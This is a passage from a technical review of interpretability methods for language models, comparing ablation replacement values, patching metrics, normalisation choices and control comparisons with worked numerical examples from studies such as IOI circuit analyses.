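Heimersheim and Nanda regard the mean as slightly more principled than zero because an activation of zero has no special meaning. Networks trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, can be an exception because they can learn to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages a network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes its behaviour harder to localise.

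Zero ablation is still useful in some cases. *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads that emerge when models learn to reason, used it because the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study took a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them. The choice between zero and mean ablation also doesn't always change the answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reached the same main conclusions with both.

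Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the prompt x, as in zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. Noise and counterfactual ablation are partial. Noise ablation replaces the activation A(x) with A(x) + ε, which still contains A(x), and counterfactual ablation uses the activation from a modified prompt π(x), which usually shares most of its words with x. If a partial ablation has a small effect, the component may be unimportant, or the replacement may have kept enough information about x to preserve the model's behavior.

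### The reference distribution and the pairing of prompts

The term "mean ablation" does not specify how many prompts are averaged or whether each token position gets its own mean. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts for each IOI template. Miller and colleagues found that the measured faithfulness of the IOI circuit rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. A mean over a single prompt is a resample ablation, so a mean over a few prompts falls between resample ablation and a mean over many prompts. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts, separately for each token position, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* used 96 prompts and one average for all positions.

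Averaging activations separately at each position can be unreliable when prompts differ in length, because few prompts may reach the later positions. If only one prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and the ablation removes nothing. To avoid this, Li and Janson pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also left the first position unchanged. It holds the same padding token for every prompt, so it carries no information about the prompt, but it may still matter to the computation because heads may attend to it when nothing elsewhere is relevant.

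Unequal lengths also complicate resample ablation. After trying other arrangements, Li and Janson kept only the first tokens of the prompt that supplies the activations if it was too long, and padded it on the left if it was too short. Even when lengths match, position 8 may hold a name in one sentence and a verb in another. Resampling did much more damage on the IOI task, which has many templates, than on the greater-than task, which has only one ("The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", to be continued with a later year).

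Counterfactual ablation largely avoids this problem by changing only a few words, but then the choice of words decides what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt. Applied to a prompt with the names "Mary and John … John", where the answer is "Mary", they are:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
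| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of the above |

Zhang and Nanda found that which names they corrupted strongly affected which heads patching identified. Patching missed at least two of the three name mover heads when they corrupted only the second mention of the subject, but almost every combination of method and metric found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead.

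Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces the original name with a random one, the network has to prefer the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name. The benchmark therefore fixes the counterfactuals for every prompt.

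Some behaviours have no suitable prompt pairs. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so patching from the second prompt into the first would put the activation for "a" where the one for "city" belongs.

### Noise compared with token replacement

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the corruption method affects the results of activation patching. They compared adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, as Meng and colleagues had done, with replacing those tokens with similar ones, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. Both conditions used denoising.

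To test factual recall, the researchers used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, and each served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. The researchers restored windows of five adjacent MLP layers at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt with noise, but that peak was hardly visible when they used token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement, and the gap appeared with both probability and logit difference as the metric.

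For the IOI task they used GPT-2 small and 500 prompts, corrupted the second mention of the subject, and restored one attention head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over heads. Scored by probability, the two corruptions detected different members of the known circuit:

| Class of head | Token replacement | Noise |
|---|---|---|
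| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

When Zhang and Nanda added noise, head 0.10 also appeared to hurt the network's performance. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps, by attending from the second mention of the subject to the first and signalling that the name is a repeat. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise largely removed this attention.

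Noise also made the name movers, much later in the network, behave abnormally. On clean prompts, their attention to the indirect object averaged 0.58. Token replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the two names' roles. With noise, attention to the right name fell to 0.26, and the wrong name received 0.21. Noise had removed the information about which name to copy, and it had also stopped the copying heads from working as they do on any normal prompt.

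Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that after noise, other corrupted information was still reaching the name movers.

They recommend token replacement wherever suitable pairs exist, but they do not conclude that noise always exaggerates peaks. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, token replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did on addition and subtraction, and the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication. This means no fixed correction can convert one method's results into the other's.

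On the greater-than task, with logit difference as the metric, Zhang and Nanda list five heads found by token replacement, three of which (7.10, 9.1 and 10.4) were also found by adding noise. This is more overlap than their description of the two sets as mostly disjoint suggests. Adding noise also picked out heads that earlier studies had not found, and its results were generally erratic.

Part of the disagreement may have a simpler cause than abnormal behaviour. Replacing one landmark with another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, but strong noise may destroy that information too. Adding noise would then also reveal components that use it.

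The scale of the noise needs care. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore. The notation can also be misread. Li and Janson describe the usual noise as having nine times the variance of the embeddings, which means three times their standard deviation. Zhang and Nanda write N(0, ν) and set ν to three times the standard deviation, although the second number in this notation is normally a variance. For embeddings with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.3 if ν is the standard deviation and about 0.55 if it is the variance.

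### The off-distribution problem

An activation is off-distribution if it is unlike any that the network produces on ordinary inputs. When researchers insert such an activation and the output gets worse, they cannot tell whether the network relied on the information they removed or whether the output got worse only because the inserted activation was unlike any that occurred in training.

The problem is older than activation patching. In feature attribution, researchers look for the parts of an input that matter to a network, for instance by blanking out pixels of an image and measuring the drop in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that accuracy may drop simply because the network has never seen images with blanked pixels. They therefore retrained the network on such images before measuring its accuracy.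 This is much less useful for studying one particular network because, as Li and Janson note, retraining changes that network.

Patching from another prompt gives each component only values that it really takes, which Mueller and colleagues describe as a common argument for the method, but the combination of values can still be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose each natural activation is a pair of numbers, and together these pairs fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Copying the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. They prove that with enough such patches this must happen for almost any shape, the exception being a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They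 also tested three common types of intervention in real models, and each produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other.

Leaving the distribution does not by itself invalidate a result. Grant and colleagues consider a divergence harmless to many claims if later computations ignore it, and pernicious if it activates parts of the network that are silent on natural inputs. Their example of the pernicious kind is a network that receives four numbers h₁ to h₄ and computes three hidden units:

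u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if the sum of the units is positive. Inputs from class A give the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), with sums of 0.25 and 0.5. Inputs from class B give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), and both sums are 0.

Now suppose researchers add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation. The sums become 0.5 and 0.25, so the network chooses class A both times. The sum of 0.5 comes entirely from u₃, which is 0 on all four natural activations. In that case the intervention succeeded through a route the network never uses, so its success doesn't show how the network represents the class.

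The same network shows how a mean can mislead. The average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which makes all three units 0, so the network would not assign it to class A. A mean of natural activations may not be natural, and its effect may not be midway between theirs.

Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far an intervention takes activations from their natural distribution. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, automates a check of this kind. It fits a Gaussian to each component's natural activations, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes the distance of a patched activation a:

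D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, the check flags any activation with a D above 2. That threshold makes sense for a single number but not for a long vector, because typical distances grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. An ordinary draw from a 64-dimensional Gaussian has a D of about 8, so the check would flag nearly everything. It is better to compare a patched activation's D with those of natural activations held out when fitting the Gaussian. Even then, checking one component at a time cannot detect values that are natural individually but not in combination, which is how the problem arises in patching.

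### One program with two correct circuits

Researchers can try to settle which replacement value is right by testing the candidates on a network whose circuit is already known. Miller and colleagues did this with tiny transformers produced by Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a network. One of them, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". It uses only its first MLP layer and head 1.0, the single attention head in its second layer.

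One edge runs directly from the input to head 1.0. It carries each character's identity and position, but the program uses only the position. Does the edge belong to the circuit?

- Under zero ablation it does. Setting the edge to zero destroys the information about position, and the program fails.
- Under resample ablation it does not. The third character of any other input is also in third position, so the replacement supplies the same information about position and the output stays the same.

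Conmy and colleagues had used this network to test three automated methods for finding circuits. They counted as correct the edges required under zero ablation, but the methods used resample ablation or approximations to it, and none fully recovered those edges. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to score edges and compared the results with the edges required under resample ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

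The "true" circuit therefore depends on the replacement value, even in a network its designers understand completely. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on whether finding the position counts as part of the task. Mean ablation could lead to either conclusion, because a separate mean for each position preserves the position, while a single mean for all positions would erase it.

For the IOI task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if it should take that decision as given. But zero ablation may also damage a trained network by pushing its activations off distribution, so some components that only zero ablation finds may not be part of that decision.

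Some findings depend on the replacement value. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they came from than on other bands. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it was absent under zero ablation. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence because the larger models got almost nothing right, which left hardly any room for a difference. The mean-ablation result is more informative because the circuits still had an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 on their own band.

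In a similar case, *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked the heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone and checked how well the ranking picked out the backup heads for the IOI task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with Gaussian replacement and 0.753 with mean ablation. A ranking based on ablating heads in combination scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with the same four baselines.

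### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well the network could have done on a task without a given component. They distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can hurt performance. Deletion removes information that the network needed, and only this harm reflects the component's importance. Spoofing gives the network misleading information, which either makes it process the prompt as if it were a different one or contradicts information from other components.

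Their simplest example has two possible prompts and two possible answers, and one component encodes which prompt the network received. If the network lost this information, it should give each answer a probability of 0.5. The loss, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another), would be log 2, or about 0.69. If researchers instead insert the activation from the other prompt, the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. The component normally produces that activation on the other prompt, so spoofing can occur even when the inserted activation is not off-distribution.

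Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum by choosing the constant that does the least harm. If P(x) stands for the network's output probabilities on the prompt x, the constant is

a* = argminₐ E[KL(P(x) ‖ P(x | do(A = a)))]

where E is the average over the prompts of the task. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson begin with the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than optimal ablation, which uses the constant that minimizes expected loss. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so their expected loss cannot be lower. Resample ablation draws its replacement independently of the prompt, so its expected loss is an average of the expected losses of many constants, and that average cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Li and Janson conclude that any loss above that of optimal ablation comes entirely from spoofing.

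They compared the methods on every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task:

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
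| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation does nine times as much harm as the optimal constant. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components is also the closest to counterfactual ablation's. The two methods give nearly the same loss for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times as high under counterfactual ablation, so they must differ greatly on some of the components with the largest effects.

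The gaps were similar for circuits. Li and Janson searched under each method for the best IOI circuit with 1,000 of the 32,491 edges. Optimal ablation outside the circuit gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling.

They also applied the idea to factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7% with the constant and to 12.3% with noise. In this case, the constant also showed more clearly which layers matter. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to play little part, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with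 noise.

### Optimal ablation as a default

These results make a good case for optimal ablation as an answer to Li and Janson's question, but they do not establish it as the right default for every study, for several reasons.

The constant can also help the model perform the task. Suppose the right answer is "Paris" on 90% of a task's prompts. Replacing a component that looks up the city with a constant that always favours "Paris" would keep the loss low, so the component would seem unimportant. This counts as a total ablation because the constant contains no information about any particular prompt, but it does contain information about the task. The lower loss would then come partly from that information, not just from less spoofing.

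Li and Janson acknowledge a related risk, that the fitted constant may activate mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because unused mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. Their argument is less reassuring given the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2, which also appeared when researchers optimised an intervention for its effect on the output.

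Independent evidence is mixed. Mueller and colleagues searched for circuits with a fast approximation to edge patching and three different replacement values. They scored each method by how far its circuits' behaviour was from the full network's across a range of sizes, so lower is better:

| Task and model | Counterfactual | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
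| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Multiple-choice questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Counterfactual ablation ranked first each time, and optimal ablation was not consistently better than the mean. But Mueller and colleagues also used counterfactual ablation to evaluate the circuits, which they say favours circuits found in the same way. In a network trained to contain a known IOI circuit, where they could check which edges each method found, counterfactual ablation scored lowest, at 0.73, compared with 0.77 for optimal ablation and 0.78 for the mean, where 1 is perfect. They fitted the constants for optimal ablation before searching for the circuit, whereas Li and Janson fit both together, so they did not test the full method.

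Cost is another obstacle. Every component needs its own optimisation, and Mueller and colleagues found that the method becomes impractical as models grow.

The best replacement value depends on the question. Paired prompts are more informative for finding which components distinguish one name from another, because only the name differs between them. Optimal ablation is better for estimating how much a task depends on a component when no good pairs exist.

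It also requires researchers to choose the prompts and the loss, including whether the loss compares the ablated network with the original one or with the correct answers. If a component feeds several others, they can fit one constant for all of its edges or one for each. Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each token position when they ablated single components, but only one for all positions when they evaluated circuits. In the X-Proportion model, that last choice would decide the result, because only separate constants could preserve the position and make the disputed edge unnecessary.

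## Stating the metric

After researchers decide what to change and what to put in its place, they still have to turn the network's output into a number. The output is a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which in GPT-2 means about 50,000 logits at each position. A metric reduces these to a single score. Four metrics are common, with r standing for the right answer:

- Probability: P(r) = exp(logit(r)) / Σ exp(logit(t)), where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary.
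- Logit difference: logit(r) − logit(r′), where r′ is a chosen wrong answer. It equals log(P(r) / P(r′)), because the softmax divides both terms by the same sum.
- KL divergence: Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t)), where P is the original network's distribution over tokens and Q is the distribution after the intervention. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise.
- Accuracy: the share of prompts on which the right answer has the highest logit. On a single prompt it is either 1 or 0.

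### Four metrics on one set of logits

Suppose a network has a vocabulary of only four tokens and should complete an IOI prompt with "Mary". The table shows its logits before any intervention and after three different ablations, followed by the four metrics:

| Run | Mary | John | the | a | Probability of "Mary" | Logit difference | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
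| Original | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.64 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Both names fall by 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.21 | 3 | 0.47 | 0 |
| "John" rises by 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.12 | 1 |
| "The" and "a" swap | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.64 | 3 | 0.15 | 1 |

The ablation that lowers both names has the largest effect by probability, KL divergence and accuracy, but no effect on the logit difference. The ablation that raises "John" is the only one that changes the logit difference, and it leaves accuracy at 1 because "Mary" is still the top answer. Swapping "the" and "a" changes only the KL divergence. Which component matters most therefore depends on the question. The logit difference gives the right ranking if researchers want to know how the network ranks "Mary" above "John", but it misses the most important component if they want to know how the network comes to output "Mary" at all.

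Probability depends on the logits exponentially, so the same change in a logit can change the probability a lot or hardly at all. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit raises a probability of 0.30 to 0.76, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.999. The logarithm of the probability, another common metric, also levels off as the answer approaches certainty.

Accuracy changes only when the top answer does. If ten components each contribute a little, ablating any one of them may leave accuracy unchanged, or one may seem solely responsible because it happens to push the answer over the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous metrics for finding components and consider accuracy more suitable for confirming a finished circuit. They illustrate the problem with a patching experiment on "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" in GPT-2 medium. The rank of the right answer jumped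 around layer 15, while its probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. The choice of metric could therefore change which layer a researcher identifies as most important.

KL divergence doesn't require researchers to choose an answer, and it counts every change in the output, including changes that have nothing to do with the task. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether an ablation helped or hurt. It can also become infinite through rounding. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, got infinite values for Pythia-160M because some very small probabilities were rounded to zero. Computing the log probabilities directly from the logits avoids this.

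### Why probability can miss harmful components

Some components lower the score of the right answer, such as the negative name mover heads 10.7 and 11.10 in the IOI circuit. When Zhang and Nanda restored single heads after token replacement, both heads stood out by logit difference and KL divergence, but 11.10 did not stand out by probability.

In the corrupted run, the network gave the original correct name an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a harmful head can lower this probability, but not below zero, so no head could score less than −0.03. The average effect over all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the detection threshold of two standard deviations below the average was about −0.027. To reach it, restoring a head had to cut the probability from 0.03 to 0.003. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and so missed the threshold.

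Unlike a probability, which can't fall below 0, the logit difference has no floor. On a prompt where the right name has a probability of exactly 0.03, a head that lowers the name's logit by 1 lowers the probability by only 0.019, and it would have to lower the logit by about 2.3 to reach the threshold. The logit difference falls by the full 1 or 2.3.

Probability is more likely to miss negative heads when the corruption is stronger. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original right name fell to 0.0005, and they could detect the two negative heads with logit difference but not with probability. When they used noise instead, the probability fell only to 0.13, which left enough room for a further drop to reveal both heads.

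This floor matters most in denoising, where the starting probability is low by design. In a noising experiment, removing a harmful head raises the probability of the right answer, which starts at 49% on average for IOI prompts. But if the network is already nearly certain of the answer, the ceiling at 1 can also hide a harmful head.

### Where factual recall appears to happen

The metric can also change where in the prompt a computation seems to take place. Meng and colleagues had argued that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of five MLP layers at every token position and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

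| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last subject token seems more than four times as important as the middle subject tokens when the metric is probability, but only slightly more important when it is logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total effect.

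The exponential probably explains part of this gap. If the right answer starts at a probability of 0.01, a patch that adds 2 to its logit raises the probability by 0.06, while one that adds 4 raises it by 0.35. The second effect is twice as large in logits but nearly six times as large in probability, so a plot of probabilities makes the strongest location look more dominant. The logit differences still show an effect at the last subject token, but give much less support to the idea that recall is concentrated there.

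### The case for logit difference and its cost

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference as the main metric for finding components, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. One reason is that it cancels any effect that raises the logits of both answers equally. A head that raises the logits of all names equally helps the network predict "Mary", but it doesn't help the network choose "Mary" over "John", so it should not count as part of the IOI circuit.

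The other reason is that the logit difference is close to a linear function of the residual stream. A component that always adds 1 to the logit difference has a measured effect of about 1 regardless of what the other components do, but its effect on the probability depends on how probable the answer already was.

A drawback of the logit difference is that it depends on only two logits. In the table of invented logits, it is unchanged by an ablation after which the network no longer predicts a name. It can also rise when a patch simply damages the network, because a corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer the higher logit, and damage that makes the two logits more equal raises the difference. In the earlier example, the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" was 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that destroyed all information about the city would bring it to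 0, which is half of the gap, and a patch that restored half of the preference for "Paris" would get the same score.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately. If a patch increases the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" without making "Paris" more probable, it has only weakened "Rome". They also suggest always computing several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the network. When the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference the most.

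### Tasks with more than two answers

Many tasks have no single wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", where the next noun should be a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", where it should be an inanimate cause. After comparing several metrics, they chose the average logit of a set of nouns for people minus the average logit of a set of inanimate nouns. Each set had between 401 and 450 nouns, depending on which words each model's vocabulary contained as single tokens, so the scores of different models are not based on exactly the same words. The average also weights every noun equally, including those the model would almost never use in that sentence.

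Wu, Tonin and Cevher describe a version that sums the logits in each set instead of averaging them. If the sets differ in size, adding the same constant to every logit changes the difference of sums but leaves the network's probabilities and the difference of averages unchanged.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses ten levels of confidence as the possible answers and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine from the logit of the original answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions and subtracts the mean logit of all four options, including the right answer, from the logit of the right answer. This gives exactly three quarters of the value obtained by subtracting the mean of the other three, so a reader needs the formula to compare the numbers. Both studies also report how an intervention affects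 the top answer, which shows whether a shift in the logits was large enough to change the network's behaviour.

### Metrics compared on the same circuits

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the choice of metric leads researchers to pick the wrong circuit. They took pairs of circuits of equal size and computed KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference, P(r) − P(r′), from the same runs. On separate prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network and called the one that did so more often the better circuit. (For the greater-than task, they used the share of correct answers instead.) The table shows how often each metric preferred the worse circuit under resample ablation:

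| Circuits compared | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known circuits with some components swapped, 14 tasks | 3.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Circuits found by automated methods, 4 tasks in pretrained models | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |

KL divergence did best on the edited circuits and worst on the discovered ones, so no metric had a general advantage. Agreement between metrics also doesn't guarantee that they ranked the circuits correctly. For the discovered circuits in pretrained models, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across three replacement values.

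The replacement value mattered more than the metric. For the same discovered circuits, the error rate of KL divergence rose from 18.0% with resampling to 27.6% with means and 41.2% with zeros. Part of this increase may come from the test itself, because Geng and colleagues always used resampling to decide which circuit was better.

The researchers' standard for the better circuit is also a form of accuracy. They acknowledge that a small change in the probabilities can alter the top answer if two answers are almost tied, while a much larger change elsewhere may not. One circuit can therefore reproduce the network's probabilities more closely than another but match its top answers less often. Some of the errors in the table may only reflect this difference between continuous and discrete metrics. But when the researchers restored some of the full network's activations outside the circuits,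 the ranking by KL divergence changed to favor the better circuit in 96 of 100 selected cases, so the replaced activations must also have contributed to the errors.

### Normalisation

Researchers often convert a raw score into a percentage of the full network's score. Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's score by the clean score, but Zhang and Nanda first subtract the corrupted score from both. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 for the circuit. Dividing by the clean score gives 50%, while subtracting the corrupted score first gives 75%. The two formulas agree for every circuit only if the corrupted score is zero.

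A score of 100% means that the metric has the same value as in the full network, but the output may still differ. In the table of invented logits, lowering both names' logits by the same amount preserves 100% of the logit difference, although the network's top answer is now "the".

Both formulas become unstable if the denominator is close to zero. One remedy is to leave out prompts with a small denominator. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) drops every pair of prompts whose clean and corrupted scores differ by less than 0.5. Punzo and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model favoured the right kind of noun on both prompts, which left 45% to 50% of the pairs, and then required a gap of more than 0.5. Their circuits therefore describe how the models behave when they succeed at the task, which is about half of the time. *Query Circuits*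 (2025) instead limits the score to between 0 and 1, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a ratio only if the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero.

### The order of averaging

With more than one prompt, researchers can average the scores first and then divide, or divide on each prompt and then average the ratios. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are:

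| Prompt | Full network | Circuit | Circuit / full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 300% |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 187.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 4.5/4.5, or 100%, while the average of the ratios is 187.5%. The circuit is 2 too low on one prompt and 2 too high on the other, and the ratio of the averages is 100% only because these errors cancel.

The two numbers differ because the ratio of averages weights each prompt by the full network's score on it, while the average of ratios weights all prompts equally. The ratio of averages here is 8/9 × 75% + 1/9 × 300% = 100%. In the average of ratios, a few prompts on which the full network barely prefers the right answer can dominate the result.

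Wang and colleagues reported the IOI circuit's score as a ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues recomputed it as an average of ratios and got substantially higher percentages. Both versions are still in use. Punzo and colleagues average the ratios, as does *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models. *The Validation Gap* also uses this average to choose a circuit's size, adding 20 connections at a time until the score is between 99% and 101%. The search could stop at a different circuit if it used a ratio of averages instead.

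### The spread between prompts

Any way of averaging can hide large differences between prompts. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores were also consistently higher for sentences that mention the subject before the indirect object. They concluded that the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts, and asked researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

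Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, rather than one circuit for many prompts. One prompt still had an error of 20, meaning that its circuit's normalised score was 20 away from the ideal value of 1. For the same prompt, a circuit with only 31 connections had an error of 0.27, and some larger circuits had errors of around 80. The largest errors generally occurred on prompts where the full network's clean and corrupted scores were almost equal. Before normalisation, the errors on these prompts tended to be smaller than on others.

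Near-zero denominators probably also explain the extreme outliers that Miller and colleagues found. If the full network's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01, a circuit with a logit difference of 2 scores 20,000%. But a few such prompts cannot explain a wide range in the middle half of the data. The raw difference between the circuit and the full network on each prompt helps separate the two cases, because a near-zero denominator cannot inflate it.

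### What to report about the metric

- The formula. For KL divergence, this includes which distribution comes first, because swapping them changes the value.
- The answer tokens. If the metric uses sets of answers, the report should list them for each model and say whether the researchers summed or averaged their logits.
- The normalisation, with the clean and corrupted scores in their original units and the number of prompts left out because of a small denominator.
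- The order of averaging.
- The distribution over prompts, such as the median, the quartiles and the worst cases, for the raw differences as well as the normalised scores.

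## Reference scores, controls and uncertainty

A logit difference of 1 after an ablation may mean that the network has lost most of a behaviour or none of it. To tell which, researchers need a reference score, the second sense of "baseline". The usual comparisons each rule out a different rival explanation:

| Comparison | Rival explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Clean run | The network scored no better before the ablation |
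| Corrupted run | The network would have scored as high without the patch |
| Random components of the same number and kind | Changing that much of the network has this effect anywhere |
| Circuit for an unrelated task | Almost every task needs these components |
| Untrained network | The method would give this result for any network of this design |

### The clean and corrupted scores

The clean and corrupted scores set the scale for interpreting a patched score. A patched score of 1 closes five eighths of the gap between them if the corrupted run scores −4 and the clean run scores 4, but only one sixth if the corrupted run scores 0.9 and the clean run scores 1.5. All three scores should come from the same prompts.

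Neither score shows that the chosen components matter more than others. Removing enough of any network destroys its behaviour, so a large drop from the clean score may reflect only how much the researchers removed.

### Random components and unrelated tasks

Suppose ablating a circuit of 20 heads lowers accuracy from 90% to 30%. If ablating 20 random heads lowers it to 40%, most of the drop comes from losing any 20 heads, and only the other 10 points are evidence about this circuit.

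*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026) makes this comparison in five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers estimated every component's effect with two fast approximations to patching, EAP-IG and RelP, and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit is the set of components in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts. They built circuits from heads and MLP layers, and separately from single MLP neurons.

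They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. "Extra damage" in the table is the accuracy lost minus the accuracy lost with a random control, as a share of the original accuracy. The "specificity gap" is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average it loses when the circuits of the other five tasks are ablated.

| Measure | Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
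|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra damage, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
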